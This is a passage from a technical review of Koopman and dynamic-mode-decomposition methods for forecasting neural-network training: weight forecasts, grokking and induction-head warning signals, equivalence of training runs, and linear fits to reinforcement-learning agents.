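In *Applications of Koopman Mode Analysis to Neural Networks*, Manojlović and colleagues had several aims, including removing unneeded weights and estimating how many layers a network needs. They also proposed using the Koopman eigenvalues to recognize a bad initialization early, so that an engineer could restart the run before wasting much time on it. This is the earliest use of these methods on training that resembles a warning. It applies to runs that fail to learn from the start, which are easier to predict than a sudden change in a run that has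 been going well. The loss curve may also reveal a stuck run after the same few epochs, without extra computation.

### Choosing which weights to trust

Forecasting every weight tends to fail as networks get deeper. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Differential Training Guided by Training Dynamics*, found this when they tested the approach of Tano and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using fully connected networks of two, four and six layers. They alternated three epochs of ordinary training with a forecast of the next five steps. Errors also accumulate, because a bad forecast gives the network weights that the optimizer would not have reached, and the next fit starts from those weights.

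Wang and colleagues therefore accept only some of the forecasts. Their method, Predictive Differential Training, first runs the ordinary optimizer for several epochs and saves the weights after each one. It then fits DMD to these snapshots and forecasts τ steps ahead. A weight takes its forecast value only if it passes two tests:

- At every step of the forecast, the weight has moved in the same direction as in the optimizer's own latest update.
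- The total forecast change is larger than that update but at most τ times as large.

If the optimizer has just raised a weight by 0.01 and τ is 5, a forecast rise of 0.03 passes, but a rise of 0.08 or any fall fails. Weights whose forecasts fail keep the optimizer's values. Ordinary training then resumes.

With this selection, training reached the ordinary optimizer's best loss in 10 to 40 percent less time, and final accuracy did not suffer. Wang and colleagues tested networks from small fully connected ones to ViT-Huge, a large image model, and datasets as large as ImageNet. This speedup is far smaller than a factor of 141, but it applies to the whole time needed to reach a given loss, not just to the skipped steps.

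It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the linear model. An accepted forecast is always a longer step in the direction the weight was already moving, so it acts much like a temporary increase in that weight's learning rate. In Wang and colleagues' introductory example, gradient descent took 53 steps to minimize a function of six variables. Tripling the learning rate for three of the variables reduced this to 25 steps, and Predictive Differential Training reduced it to 27.

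The two tests also limit what we can learn from the results about using forecasts as warnings. The method discards every forecast that a weight will reverse direction or grow unusually fast. This is sensible when the goal is to avoid damaging the network, but an engineer looking for trouble would want these forecasts and would need to know how often they came true.

Others have replaced the linear fit with a learned one. In 2023, Jang and colleagues introduced weight nowcasting, in which a separate model is trained on saved checkpoints from other runs to learn how weights usually evolve. Wang and colleagues object that such a predictor depends on which runs it learned from, and that it needs more computing resources as the network grows. The first objection is serious for predicting failures, since a collection of successful runs contains no examples of failure.

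One can also keep the linear rule but learn the dictionary of observables. In *Learning Linear Embeddings for Non-Linear Network Dynamics with Koopman Message Passing* (2023), learned observables predicted weights better than DMD, except when the model being trained was a linear regression. Gradient descent on a linear regression is already linear in the weights, so DMD can capture it without learned observables.

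### How predictable the next updates are

Three members of the same group later measured how well recent updates predict the next ones, rather than trying to speed up training. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) compared DMD with two simpler methods. Each method used the last five updates to forecast the total movement over the next five.

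- Inertia repeats the last update five times.
- The linear trend fits a straight line to the recent updates of each weight and extends it.
- DMD takes the updates as its snapshots and runs five steps ahead. Five updates give only four pairs of successive snapshots, so there is no data left over to check the fit.

Wang, Tang and Qi tested forecasts on image classifiers and language models. For image classification on CIFAR-10, they combined five architectures with six optimizer settings and trained each of the 30 combinations for 50 epochs. An update in these runs is the change over one epoch, so the forecast covers 5 of the 50 epochs. For language models, they used the public checkpoints of Pythia, a family of models trained for essentially one pass through their text. They tested forecasts at 123 points in each run, mainly for the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. A Pythia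 update is the change over 1,000 training steps, so the forecast covers 5,000 of the 143,000 steps.

Their simplest measure is the share of weights whose movement over the next five updates has the same sign as the last update. Random guessing would give 0.5. To see what DMD adds, they measured the share again using only the weights for which the DMD forecast agreed in sign with the last update. In the image runs, the share rose most, by a median of 0.118, in parts of the network where it was already between 0.6 and 0.7. At that rate, predictions that were right about 65 percent of the time could be right about 77 percent of the time for the selected weights.

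Above that range, inertia already works well, so DMD has little to correct. Far below it, there is little regularity for either method to find. Weights selected with DMD also kept their direction more often than those selected with the linear trend. But each method selects its own set of weights, so this result doesn't compare their errors on the same weights. It supports using DMD to decide which weights to trust, as Predictive Differential Training does, but doesn't show whether DMD's forecast values are more accurate than the linear trend's.

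Within each network, some parameters were much easier to predict than others. Biases and the parameters of normalization layers, which keep signals within a standard range, moved more regularly than the large weight matrices. DMD predicted their direction better than that of the matrices in all 32 runs compared, and inertia did so in 29. But these parameters make up only 0.06 percent of Pythia-70M. In Pythia they are also exempt from weight decay, a constant pull toward zero, so their type may not be the only reason they were easier to predict.

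Part of the problem with the weight matrices is that a DMD forecast is always a combination of recent updates, so it cannot contain movement in a new direction. Wang, Tang and Qi measured how much of the actual movement lay outside the recent directions. Their figures imply that, for a typical group of 16 matrix weights in the image runs, the best combination could reach a cosine of only 0.58 with the actual movement, where 1 is perfect alignment. If the movement had been in a random direction, the best combination would typically have reached 0.56. With larger groups that follow the network's structure, such as all the weights of one attention head, about 6 percent of observations were clearly more predictable. Most of these groups did not stay predictable for long.

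### Language models that double back

The Pythia models were even harder to forecast. The sign measure for their weight matrices soon fell below 0.5, and in Pythia-70M it reached 0.43 at step 98,000. A typical weight was then more likely to reverse direction than to continue, so forecasting by inertia was less accurate than guessing the direction at random.

DMD can use a negative eigenvalue to represent a reversal, but its forecasts predicted far too little movement. In the 14-million-parameter model, the predicted movement stayed below half of the actual movement from step 58,000 on. Larger models reached this point earlier, with the 1.4-billion-parameter model reaching it at step 11,000. By the end, the predicted movement was only 13 to 38 percent of the actual movement.

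Meanwhile the largest eigenvalue settled at a size between 0.59 and 0.68 in every model except the smallest, where it was 0.78. These eigenvalues describe updates, so a value of 0.65 means that each update is 0.65 times the one before. At that rate, the next five updates together would be only 1.6 times the last one and the weights would soon stop moving, but the real weights kept moving. Noise may explain the mismatch, since it shrinks fitted eigenvalues and the changes between checkpoints are very noisy.

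Two abrupt changes in the measurements illustrate how false alarms could arise. In Pythia-70M, the number of unusually predictable groups in the attention layers fell from 51 to 3 between steps 19,000 and 20,000. The count fell because the threshold for "unusual" moved, while the groups' predictability hardly changed. Wang, Tang and Qi recalculate this threshold at each checkpoint by reshuffling weights between groups. Late in the run, the size of the DMD forecast for biases and normalization parameters dropped to exactly zero and stayed there. The researchers suspect that the fit broke down, because the method returns zero when a parameter's recent updates do not vary.

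The sign measure turned upward in the attention layers of Pythia-70M around the time the loss began to rise. But a similar upturn appeared in the weight matrices of the 410-million-parameter model, whose loss did not turn upward. Calculating the measure also requires the next five updates, which on Pythia means a delay of 5,000 steps.

Within each architecture, image networks with more predictable training, in which weights kept their direction more often, tended to end with lower accuracy (median rank correlation −0.71). When Wang, Tang and Qi raised only the weight decay in one image model, the weights' movement became steadily more regular, but accuracy was 70.7 percent at the strongest setting, compared with 75.5 percent at half that strength. Two runs collapsed when the researchers increased momentum, the optimizer's tendency to keep moving in the same direction. One ended at 17 percent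 accuracy and the other at 10 percent, which is chance for ten classes. The researchers excluded both runs from all measurements, so the study doesn't show whether predictability changes before a collapse.

Wang, Tang and Qi ran one small test during live training, with two image models and three random seeds each. Allowing forecasts for any weight that passed a selection test raised accuracy by 0.62 and 0.73 percentage points over ordinary training. Allowing them only for biases and similar parameters raised it by 0.94 and 0.87 points, although fewer than 1 percent of all parameters received a forecast. They did not measure whether either version saved time.

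### Good accuracy from badly predicted weights

Weight forecasts have reached much further ahead in a simpler setting, where the weights change because the data change. *Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (Hoover, James and colleagues, 2026) retrained tiny networks at each of 400 time steps as the data drifted. In five of the six datasets, the drift repeated every 100 steps. KOMET fitted a linear model to the first 300 sets of weights and forecast the last 100 without any new data. The model's dictionary contained the main patterns of weight movement, along with sines and cosines at the drift's period, which was known in advance.

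The networks had only 17 or 27 parameters. With forecast weights, their average accuracy was between 98 and 100 percent on every dataset, close to that of networks retrained at every step. Networks that kept their weights from step 299 were between 33 and 61 percent accurate.

Retraining and frozen weights are the only two baselines, though. For a drift that repeats every 100 steps, an obvious forecast is the weights from 100 steps ago, which requires no Koopman operator. In the sixth dataset, where the classes spread steadily apart, Hoover and colleagues first fitted a straight line to each main pattern of weight movement. These lines accounted for at least 99.8 percent of the variation, leaving little to forecast with the Koopman operator.

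Before those lines were removed, the fit to the sixth dataset had an eigenvalue of size 1.94 and its forecast diverged. The retrained network classified every example correctly at every step, so the eigenvalue would have been a false alarm if used as a warning of instability. To prevent such divergence, the method rescales any eigenvalue on or outside the unit circle to just inside it. None of the five repeating datasets needed this correction. But if a training run were about to diverge, the correction would also remove the evidence from the forecast.

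Forecasts of some individual weights were very poor even when the network classified examples accurately. Hoover and colleagues report an R² of −26,718 for one bias in a network that still classified 99.5 percent of examples correctly. An R² of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one no better than guessing the average. They explain that many weights move together, so small timing errors can make the forecasts of single weights wrong while the boundary between the classes stays roughly in place. R² could also be this low if the bias barely moved, because its average would then be an almost perfect guess.

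Dogra and Redman had seen something similar in a toy network that learned the logical function OR. Some of its weights only had to exceed a threshold, by any amount. When forecasts pushed these weights too far, the network reached good performance sooner than it did with ordinary training.

### From weights to outputs

The opposite error, in which the weights are nearly right but the behavior is wrong, matters more for safety. *Mode Dynamics* (Honarvar, 2026) examined which directions of weight movement account for changes in a network's output. It analyzed a finished run and made no forecasts. It used singular value decomposition to split the run's recorded updates into modes, each a fixed pattern of movement across all the weights. For each mode, it then calculated how movement along it changed the output at each stage of training, and added up these changes.

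In Pythia-70M he used 51 checkpoints, which gave 50 modes. The output was the model's scores for all 50,304 possible next tokens, or pieces of words. He ranked the modes on one set of texts and tested them on another. The top 20 modes reproduced the change in scores since the start of training with an R² of 0.967. Yet over 128 texts, the token with the highest reconstructed score was never the one the trained model would have chosen.

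Both results can be true because R² counts all 50,304 scores, while the model's choice depends only on which one is highest. Adding detail raised agreement slowly, to 64 percent with 101 checkpoints, more precise calculation and 80 of 100 modes. With the same checkpoints and precision, the complete updates gave 97 percent agreement, so most of the remaining disagreement came from the 20 missing modes.

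Honarvar found that the directions in which the weights moved most were not the ones that mattered most for the output. The five modes with the largest effect on the scores reproduced the change with an R² of 0.73, while the five with the most weight movement reached 0.13. DMD usually keeps the directions with the most variation in the weights and drops the rest, so its forecast could follow most of the movement in the weights and still miss most of the change in behavior.

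The effect of a weight movement on the output also depends on when it happens during training. When Honarvar kept all the modes and their strengths but calculated their effects only at the initial weights, R² fell to −0.02. An accurate linear forecast of the weights therefore doesn't give a linear forecast of the output. To forecast the output, one has to run the network with the forecast weights.

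Honarvar also tested whether learning depends on the leading modes, using small language models on an induction task. In this task, one token appears twice in a sequence, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. He trained each model once to find its modes, then restarted it from the same initial weights and blocked all movement along the top mode. At step 7,000, accuracy on new sequences was 30 percent instead of 96. When he instead blocked other modes with a similar amount of movement but less effect on the output, accuracy was between 86 and 89 percent. So one direction can matter far more to learning than its share of the movement suggests. But he could identify that direction only after a complete run, and he leaves to future work the problem of finding it early enough to predict later behavior.

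Small errors in forecast weights can lead to a wrong prediction of behavior. Suppose a model refuses a request when weight w₂ is larger than weight w₁. During training, w₁ rises from 1.000 to 2.000 and w₂ from 1.010 to 1.998, so the model stops refusing. A forecast of 1.997 for w₁ and 2.000 for w₂ is off by 0.3 percent of w₁'s movement and 0.2 percent of w₂'s. Both errors are smaller than the median in Dogra and Redman's best runs, but a model with the forecast weights would still refuse.

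In a real network, many weights contribute to such a decision, and their errors may cancel or add up. The average error in the weights does not determine which. The forecast's starting time also matters. Dogra and Redman waited until most weights in the equation solver were moving in straight lines. But a sudden change in behavior may follow a plateau where the data hardly constrain what comes next, as in the small network with an exact solution.

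Weight forecasts have one practical advantage over loss forecasts because they produce a complete network. An engineer can load the forecast weights and run the same behavioral tests as on any saved checkpoint. The baseline should be the latest real checkpoint, because most behavior will not change over a short horizon and even a useless forecast would get most answers right. The useful measures are how many of the changed answers the forecast predicted correctly and how many changes it predicted that never happened.

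## Comparing training runs by their eigenvalues, and the signs of grokking

Eigenvalues also offer a way to compare two training runs. Loss curves can differ just because one run started from worse weights, and weights can differ just because the hidden units are in another order. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the Koopman eigenvalues, so *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2023; published at NeurIPS in 2024) used them to test whether networks train in equivalent ways. The paper's last experiment is about grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but learns to handle new ones only much later.

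### When two runs are equivalent

Their definition of equivalence is topological conjugacy. Suppose one system moves x to T₁(x) and another moves y to T₂(y). The systems are conjugate if some continuous map h, with a continuous inverse, satisfies

h(T₁(x)) = T₂(h(x))

for every x. Taking a step in the first system and then translating the result gives the same point as translating first and then taking a step in the second.

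Redman and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Mezić for systems in the basin of a stable resting point. It states that two such systems are conjugate, meaning that such a map h exists, if and only if their eigenvalues are equal. Under mild conditions, the eigenfunctions in these basins serve as linear coordinates, so two systems with the same eigenvalues are the same linear system in different coordinates. The map h converts x to the first system's linear coordinates, then converts back using the second system's.

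The "only if" requires both h and its inverse to be smooth. For example, x′ = 0.5x and y′ = 0.25y have different rates, but y = x|x| turns one into the other and meets the definition above. Its inverse is continuous but infinitely steep at zero, so it isn't smooth there. Different eigenvalues therefore show that two runs settle at different rates, but they don't rule out a conjugacy. Changing the learning rate alone can make the rates differ.

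Outside a single basin, two systems can have the same eigenvalues without being equivalent. The small network with an exact solution has two resting points, and across both of them the only eigenvalue with a continuous eigenfunction is 1, whatever the feature strength s. Networks that learn at very different speeds therefore have the same eigenvalues. Chaotic systems can also move quite differently while sharing the single eigenvalue 1, but Redman and colleagues assume that useful training is not chaotic.

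### Measuring the distance between two spectra

Eigenvalues from noisy data never match exactly, so Redman and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart two lists of eigenvalues are. For lists of equal length, this means pairing each eigenvalue in one list with one in the other so that the pairs are as close together as possible overall. For example, the best pairing of {0.9, 0.5} with {0.6, 0.95} matches 0.9 with 0.95 and 0.5 with 0.6.

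The distance does not account for stability. The eigenvalues 0.99 and 1.01 are on opposite sides of the unit circle, but they are only a tenth as far apart as 0.1 and 0.3, which both describe patterns that almost vanish within a few steps.

Redman and colleagues use a shuffle test to judge whether a distance is large. They keep the pairs from the best pairing and swap the two members of each pair between the lists with probability one half, then compute the distance between the new lists. They do this 100 times and report the share of shuffles in which the new lists were at least as far apart as the originals. A small share is evidence that the original lists differ.

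However, a high share in this test does not prove that two runs are equivalent. The two members of a pair always end up in different lists, so the original pairing is still available after every shuffle and the distance can never increase. The reported share is the share of shuffles that did not allow a better pairing. For {0.99, 0.5} and {1.01, 0.5}, no shuffle allows one, so the result is 100 percent even with perfect data, although the first system is stable and the second is not.

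### Optimizers and image classifiers

Redman and colleagues first tried the method on two optimizers already shown to be equivalent, online mirror descent and online gradient descent. In the version they tested, the optimizers' variables are related by x = eᵘ. With very small steps, both follow dx/dt = −x²f′(x), where f is the function to minimize and t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

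They ran each optimizer for 100 steps from 25 starting points on a function of two variables. The two optimizers' eigenvalues overlapped closely, and the difference between them was not significant, since 25 percent of shuffles produced lists at least as far apart as the originals. They also tested the bisection method, which repeatedly halves an interval and is not equivalent to either optimizer. Its eigenvalues were complex, and no shuffle produced a distance as large as the original distance between bisection and either optimizer. These fits had only 10 variables and 2,375 pairs of snapshots, so the data determined them far better than is usual for a neural network.

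Next, they trained networks with one hidden layer of 5, 10 or 40 units on the MNIST digits for one epoch, from 25 initializations per width. They also trained nine slightly altered copies of each initialization to get more data from the same region of weight space. The fits used the weights leading into the output layer, along with time-delayed values of those weights, and kept ten modes.

The eigenvalues for width 10 were close to those for width 40, while those for width 5 were farther away. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions, found significant differences between the distances. The shuffle test did not reach significance. Compared with width 40, its share was 55 percent for width 5 and 81 percent for width 10. Both shares were higher than the 25 percent for the two equivalent optimizers. The number of delays also varied, from 64 at width 5 to 8 at width 40, so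 part of the difference may come from the fitting procedure.

Redman and colleagues conclude that widening the network from 10 to 40 units helped mainly by adding capacity, not by changing how it trains. This conclusion relies on there being no clear difference in training between the two widths, and the shuffle test is weak evidence of that. The distances between runs do support it, since width-40 runs from different initializations were about as far apart as runs of widths 10 and 40.

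The third experiment compared two convolutional networks, LeNet trained on MNIST and ResNet-20 on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with three seeds each. Redman and colleagues divided the first epoch into windows of 100 steps and fitted each window separately. In both networks, the first window had the most distinctive eigenvalues, and successive windows had similar eigenvalues by about step 700. An earlier study had found a similar timeline using simpler measurements, such as the loss and the size of the gradients. Between steps 100 and 700, the eigenvalues changed more in ResNet-20 than in LeNet.

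In the first four windows, the two networks differed significantly, and between 0 and 4 percent of shuffles produced a distance at least as large. Redman and colleagues attribute this to the architecture, but the networks also learned from different images. An engineer could compare successive windows during a live run, but this would detect a change in the dynamics only after it had happened.

### Transformers that grok

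The grokking experiment used modular addition, in which a model adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number. With 97 as the divisor, for example, 60 + 50 gives 13. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) had found that constraining the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, almost eliminates grokking. A constrained model still learns to handle new examples, but at about the same time as it fits the training examples.

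Redman and colleagues trained small transformers from 20 initializations, with and without this constraint. They fitted only the first 100 steps, when the two groups still had similar test losses. They reduced the output layer's more than 65,000 weights to ten main patterns before adding 32 delays. The runs that would later grok had a pair of complex eigenvalues outside the unit circle, while the constrained runs had a pair on it.

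The constrained runs were slower to fit the training data, which might have explained the difference, so Redman and colleagues repeated the analysis with the first 200 steps of the constrained runs. They got the same result. They give no shuffle figure for either comparison.

Redman and colleagues suggest that grokking may be identifiable before it happens, but this experiment does not test that. They tried no threshold on unseen runs and did not forecast when grokking would begin. The groups differ by a known intervention, fixing the norm of the weights, so an engineer could sort the runs before training starts. This constraint may also affect the eigenvalues directly, because it stops the weights from continuing to grow. A plot of the weight norm would separate the groups without fitting a linear model.

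The conjugacy theorem does not cover these eigenvalues either. By the same argument as for the small network, no continuous eigenfunction on the basin of a stable resting point can have an eigenvalue outside the unit circle or a complex one on it. So either the short window produced misleading eigenvalues or the runs were not in such a basin. The runs with a growing pattern ended well, so an eigenvalue outside the circle early in training is not by itself a sign of failure.

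### A DMD warning tested on new runs

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tested a DMD-based alarm on transformers learning modular addition. Their signal is the failure of the linear fit, not its eigenvalues, which they interpret only when the fit is good. The procedure has four steps:

1. Every two training steps, record the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer on each of 100 fixed training examples.
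2. Summarize these 100 numbers by 19 evenly spaced percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.
3. In each window of 500 training steps, fit DMD with delay coordinates and measure how badly the fitted model reproduces the window. This error is their residual.
4. Raise an alarm if the residual exceeds ten times the run's own baseline in two successive windows.

This rule was set by a rough heuristic and tested on 17 runs with new seeds, of which 5 grokked and 12 did not. The onset of grokking was defined as the first step with at least 99 percent test accuracy. The table compares the rule with two alternatives that need only one window.

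| Alarm rule | Grokking runs caught in advance | False alarms | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times baseline, one window | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times baseline, two windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times baseline, one window | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | not given |

The AUROC was 0.93, with a 95 percent interval from 0.75 to 1.00. But on another 16 runs, 5 of which grokked, the two-window rule raised no alarms. A threshold that works for one set of seeds may therefore fail on another, even on the same task.

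The weight norm was much better than the residual at distinguishing runs that grokked from those that didn't. Across 22 runs, the highest weight norm in each run gave an AUROC of 0.98, while the highest residual gave 0.41, worse than chance. Runs that never grok can also have high residuals. The residual was more useful as an early warning. Wang, Ying and Kanamori set a threshold for each signal that gave a 50 percent false-alarm rate on one set of seeds, then tested it on another. The residual detected three of four grokking runs, a median of 274 steps in advance, and the weight norm detected none.

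An even simpler forecast uses the training settings. Nine runs with a weight decay of 1 reached onset at step 3,398 on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps. Before starting another such run, an engineer who had seen a few could usually forecast its onset to within a few hundred steps. The alarm times onset much less precisely, since the 95 percent interval for its median warning runs from 142 to 2,426 steps.

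The residual seems to identify sensitive periods. When the researchers changed the weights by about 1 percent, accuracy over the next 1,000 steps shifted about three times as much in high-residual windows as in low-residual ones. They also halved the learning rate at the alarm in ten runs, but this did not reliably speed up grokking and prevented it in one run.

### Warnings that need no Koopman fit

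An early proposal for predicting grokking used only the training loss. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, trained transformers on modular addition with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. For each combination, they measured how strongly the loss oscillated over the first 400 steps and compared this with validation accuracy at step 10,000. Maps of the two quantities across these combinations looked similar. This suggests that early oscillations can help predict whether a run will generalize, but it doesn't show that they can predict when. It also doesn't show whether measuring the oscillations improves on a prediction made from the learning rate and weight decay alone.

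Three papers from 2026 look for signals closer to the transition. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures curvature by taking one training step on batch A and then one on batch B, then returning to the starting weights and taking the steps in the opposite order. If the gradients did not depend on the weights, both orders would produce the same final weights. The signal is the distance between the two end points, divided by the product of the two step sizes. Xu dates the signal's onset to the first time it exceeds both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum.

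*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) uses the layer just before the output to measure the average squared distance between the centers of different classes, divided by the average squared spread within a class. This ratio rises as the model begins to separate the answers to held-out examples. Golwala flags a run when the ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000, a threshold chosen on one separate seed.

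Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, measure how evenly the activity in that layer spreads over different directions. If pₖ is the share of the variance along direction k, and there are d directions, the spectral entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_d ln p_d) / ln d

H equals 1 when the variance is spread evenly and 0 when it all lies along one direction. In the modular arithmetic runs, H fell below about 0.61 before the model generalized.

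| Source | Task | Runs that grokked | Warning before onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu | Translating commands into actions | 12 | 800 to 112,000 steps in 11 runs, none in one |
| Xu | Tracking the depth of nested brackets | 15 | 200 to 65,000 steps |
| Golwala | Modular multiplication | 8 | 500 to 1,300 steps, 950 on average |
| Truong and colleagues | Modular arithmetic | 10 | 1,020 steps on average |

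The longest warnings are the least useful for predicting when grokking will happen. In Xu's bracket task with a learning rate of 0.001, the signal appeared at step 200 in all three runs, but the runs grokked at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the run with the earliest signal grokked last, and the run with the latest signal grokked first.

The warning time is the grokking time minus the time of the signal. Xu reports that it grows as a power of the grokking time, with an R² of 0.99 for the command task. When the signal comes very early, the warning time and the grokking time are almost equal, so a close fit is nearly guaranteed. An engineer would also have to know the grokking time in advance to use the formula.

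Xu's rule also gives false alarms. In modular arithmetic runs that did not grok, curvature grew 30- to 50-fold, well past the rule's tenfold threshold. Although the signal is a poor predictor of when grokking will happen, Xu has evidence that it is related to the cause. In the bracket task, a disturbance designed to increase the signal halved the time to grokking, and suppressing the related part of the gradient delayed or prevented grokking in all three task families. In modular arithmetic, however, increasing the signal had no effect.

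Golwala's ratio contains more information about timing. The eight runs grokked at step 5,100 on average, and forecasting that step for every run would typically be off by about 470 steps. Forecasting grokking 950 steps after the flag reduces the typical error to 250 steps, although the 950 comes from the same eight runs. The weight norm crossed its threshold only after grokking, 450 steps later on average. Another signal, based on slow changes in the gradient, came about 2,000 steps early in some runs and more than 4,000 steps late in others.

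All eight runs grokked, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. How much warning the flag gives also depends on how slowly a model generalizes. With half of all examples in the training set, the flag and grokking coincided, and with 40 percent, the flag came 500 steps late. Even in the usual setting, accuracy 200 steps after the flag ranged from 7 to 99 percent across five seeds in a separate test.

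A collapse in spectral entropy can be a false alarm for grokking, because it also happens in simple fully connected networks that never grok. Truong and colleagues have stronger evidence that the collapse matters for grokking in transformers. When they prevented it by mixing the model's internal representations, grokking came about 5,000 steps later. When they also kept the weight norm on its usual path, the delay was about 8,300 steps.

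They also give a formula that estimates the time remaining from how far the entropy is above its threshold. It gives an average lead of 12,370 steps, with a reported average error of 4.1 percent. But the 95 percent prediction interval is plus or minus 6,000 steps, about half the average lead, and the formula accounts for only 54 percent of the variation in the remaining time. An engineer could use it to plan the next round of tests but not to pick the checkpoint just before the change.

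### Forecasts scored against false alarms

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) argues that earlier indicators were never scored as forecasts, with a lead time, a false-alarm rate and a test on unseen runs. Wang, Ying and Kanamori's DMD alarm is a partial exception, since they reported all three. Howe's study of grokking covers 466 runs, and many of the forecasters failed.

On MNIST, a forecaster that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on held-out seeds, about 60 percent of the delay before generalization. It failed when Howe fitted it to ordinary runs and tested it on runs with altered training. The weight norm also failed, and its median warning fell to zero. The alterations disrupted the same measurements that had prevented false alarms.

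On modular arithmetic, no forecasting method kept false alarms to 5 percent. Some runs that had formed the right internal structure but were unable to generalize showed stronger signs of progress than runs that were about to grok. Another label-free measurement, based on a spectrum, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. But it raised false alarms on new runs, and Howe found that it had mostly detected the experimental intervention rather than the approach of grokking. Redman and colleagues' eigenvalues may also mostly reflect an experimental intervention.

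Howe had more success with language models by forecasting a different abrupt change, the appearance of induction heads. These components copy repeated sequences, as in Honarvar's induction task. A simpler component that attends to the previous token usually forms first. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random seeds, and the ability to copy repeated sequences appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400.

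The time at which the simpler component formed put the runs in almost the right order (rank correlation 0.977) and gave a median warning of 975 steps. A threshold on the training loss, chosen in hindsight, ordered them equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe used 15 runs to set forecast intervals 300 steps wide, which contained the actual time in all 15 other runs. With the rule then fixed, the intervals also contained the actual time in all 10 runs of a wider model and 9 of 10 runs on a new synthetic language.

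To measure false alarms, Howe trained models that could not develop induction heads, either because their data contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None triggered an alarm. Howe then designed a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and all ten models blocked from developing induction heads triggered false alarms. When the alarm also required an early sign of copying in the model's output, all the false alarms disappeared.

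The rule of adding 975 steps stopped working when the learning rate or batch size changed. Across 80 runs, however, the ability appeared at about 1.19 times the step number of the alarm. Howe fixed an interval around this ratio before testing it on five new runs with a different learning rate. The interval contained the actual time in all five.

These results concern one ability in small models, and the method requires knowing which component forms first, which Howe notes is unknown for most abilities of concern. In public checkpoints of larger models, including Pythia, the previous-token component also forms before the ability to copy. But those collections have only one run per configuration, so researchers cannot use them to test whether the component's timing predicts differences between otherwise identical runs. Howe has released the small-model runs as a benchmark. The 30 identically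 configured runs would be a fair test for a Koopman fit, because it could not use differences in settings to make its predictions.

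## Reinforcement-learning agents fitted as linear control systems

So far the eigenvalues have come from a network's weights or outputs during training. One can also fit a linear model to what happens when an agent acts in its environment. A March 2026 study did this with reinforcement-learning agents on three standard benchmark tasks, at several checkpoints during training. In one case the fitted model changed while the agents' reward stayed flat, and the reward rose afterward. If this happened reliably, an engineer could anticipate a change in behavior before it affected the reward.

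### From recorded trials to a linear model

CartPole is the simplest of the three tasks. A cart carries a hinged pole, and at every step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Recorded trials provide the data for fitting the model z′ = Az + Bu.

1. Let the agent act and record the state and the chosen action at every step.
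2. Stack several successive states into one vector z. With four CartPole states, z has 16 numbers.
3. Write the action as a one-hot vector u, which has one entry per possible action. The chosen action gets a 1 and the others get a 0, so a push to the left is (1, 0) and a push to the right is (0, 1).
4. Fit A and B by least squares.

*Dynamic mode decomposition with control* (Proctor, Brunton and Kutz, 2014) introduced this regression. It stacks the states and inputs in one data matrix, so a single pseudoinverse gives both A and B.

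The 2026 study used two training algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) improves the policy using a second network that estimates future reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) does the same but limits how far one update can change the policy. The study trained 25 agents per algorithm on each task and recorded 100 trials at each checkpoint. It fitted models with four or five delays and no other nonlinear observables, and evaluated them by how well they reconstructed the recorded trajectories. This test doesn't measure how well a model would fit trajectories from a different agent.

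### Stability and controllability

The study's first measure is the size of the largest eigenvalue of A, which determines whether the fitted model is stable when there is no input. But a CartPole agent always pushes the cart left or right, so the data never include a case with no input.

The second measure is how much of the state the inputs can influence. It comes from the controllability matrix

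C = [B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

where n is the number of entries in z. The first block is the immediate effect of an input, the second is its effect one step later, and so on. The rank of C is the number of independent directions in which a sequence of inputs can move the system. Dividing by n gives the normalized rank, which is 1 if some sequence of inputs can bring the system to any state.

Take a system with two variables, in which A multiplies x₁ by 1.5 and x₂ by 0.1 at each step, and a single input.

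| Effect of the input on (x₁, x₂) | Columns of C | Normalized rank |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) and (1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) and (1.5, 0.1) | 1 |
| (1, 0.001) | (1, 0.001) and (1.5, 0.0001) | 1 |

In the first row, the input never affects x₂. In the second, the input affects both variables, and because they respond at different rates, two well-chosen inputs can produce any state. The third row has the same rank, but moving x₂ from 0 to 1 while returning x₁ to 0 requires inputs of about −714 and 1,071. A very weak influence raises the rank as much as a strong one. With real data, the rank also depends on the threshold below which the software treats a number as zero.

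One-hot actions can inflate the rank. If pushing left and pushing right had the same effect, (1, 1), the agent's choices would make no difference. The normalized rank would still be 1, because the calculation allows any numbers as inputs, including no push or three pushes at once. Using only the difference between the two columns of B would correct this.

Delays have the opposite effect. For the system in the second row, stacking two successive states in z gives it four entries but lowers the normalized rank from 1 to 0.75. The inputs can still bring the system to any state, but the next state depends on that state and a single further input, so the inputs can't set both states independently. Fits with different numbers of delays are therefore hard to compare on this measure.

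### Opposite signs on different tasks

On CartPole and LunarLander, better agents had more stable fitted models. On Acrobot, they had less stable ones.

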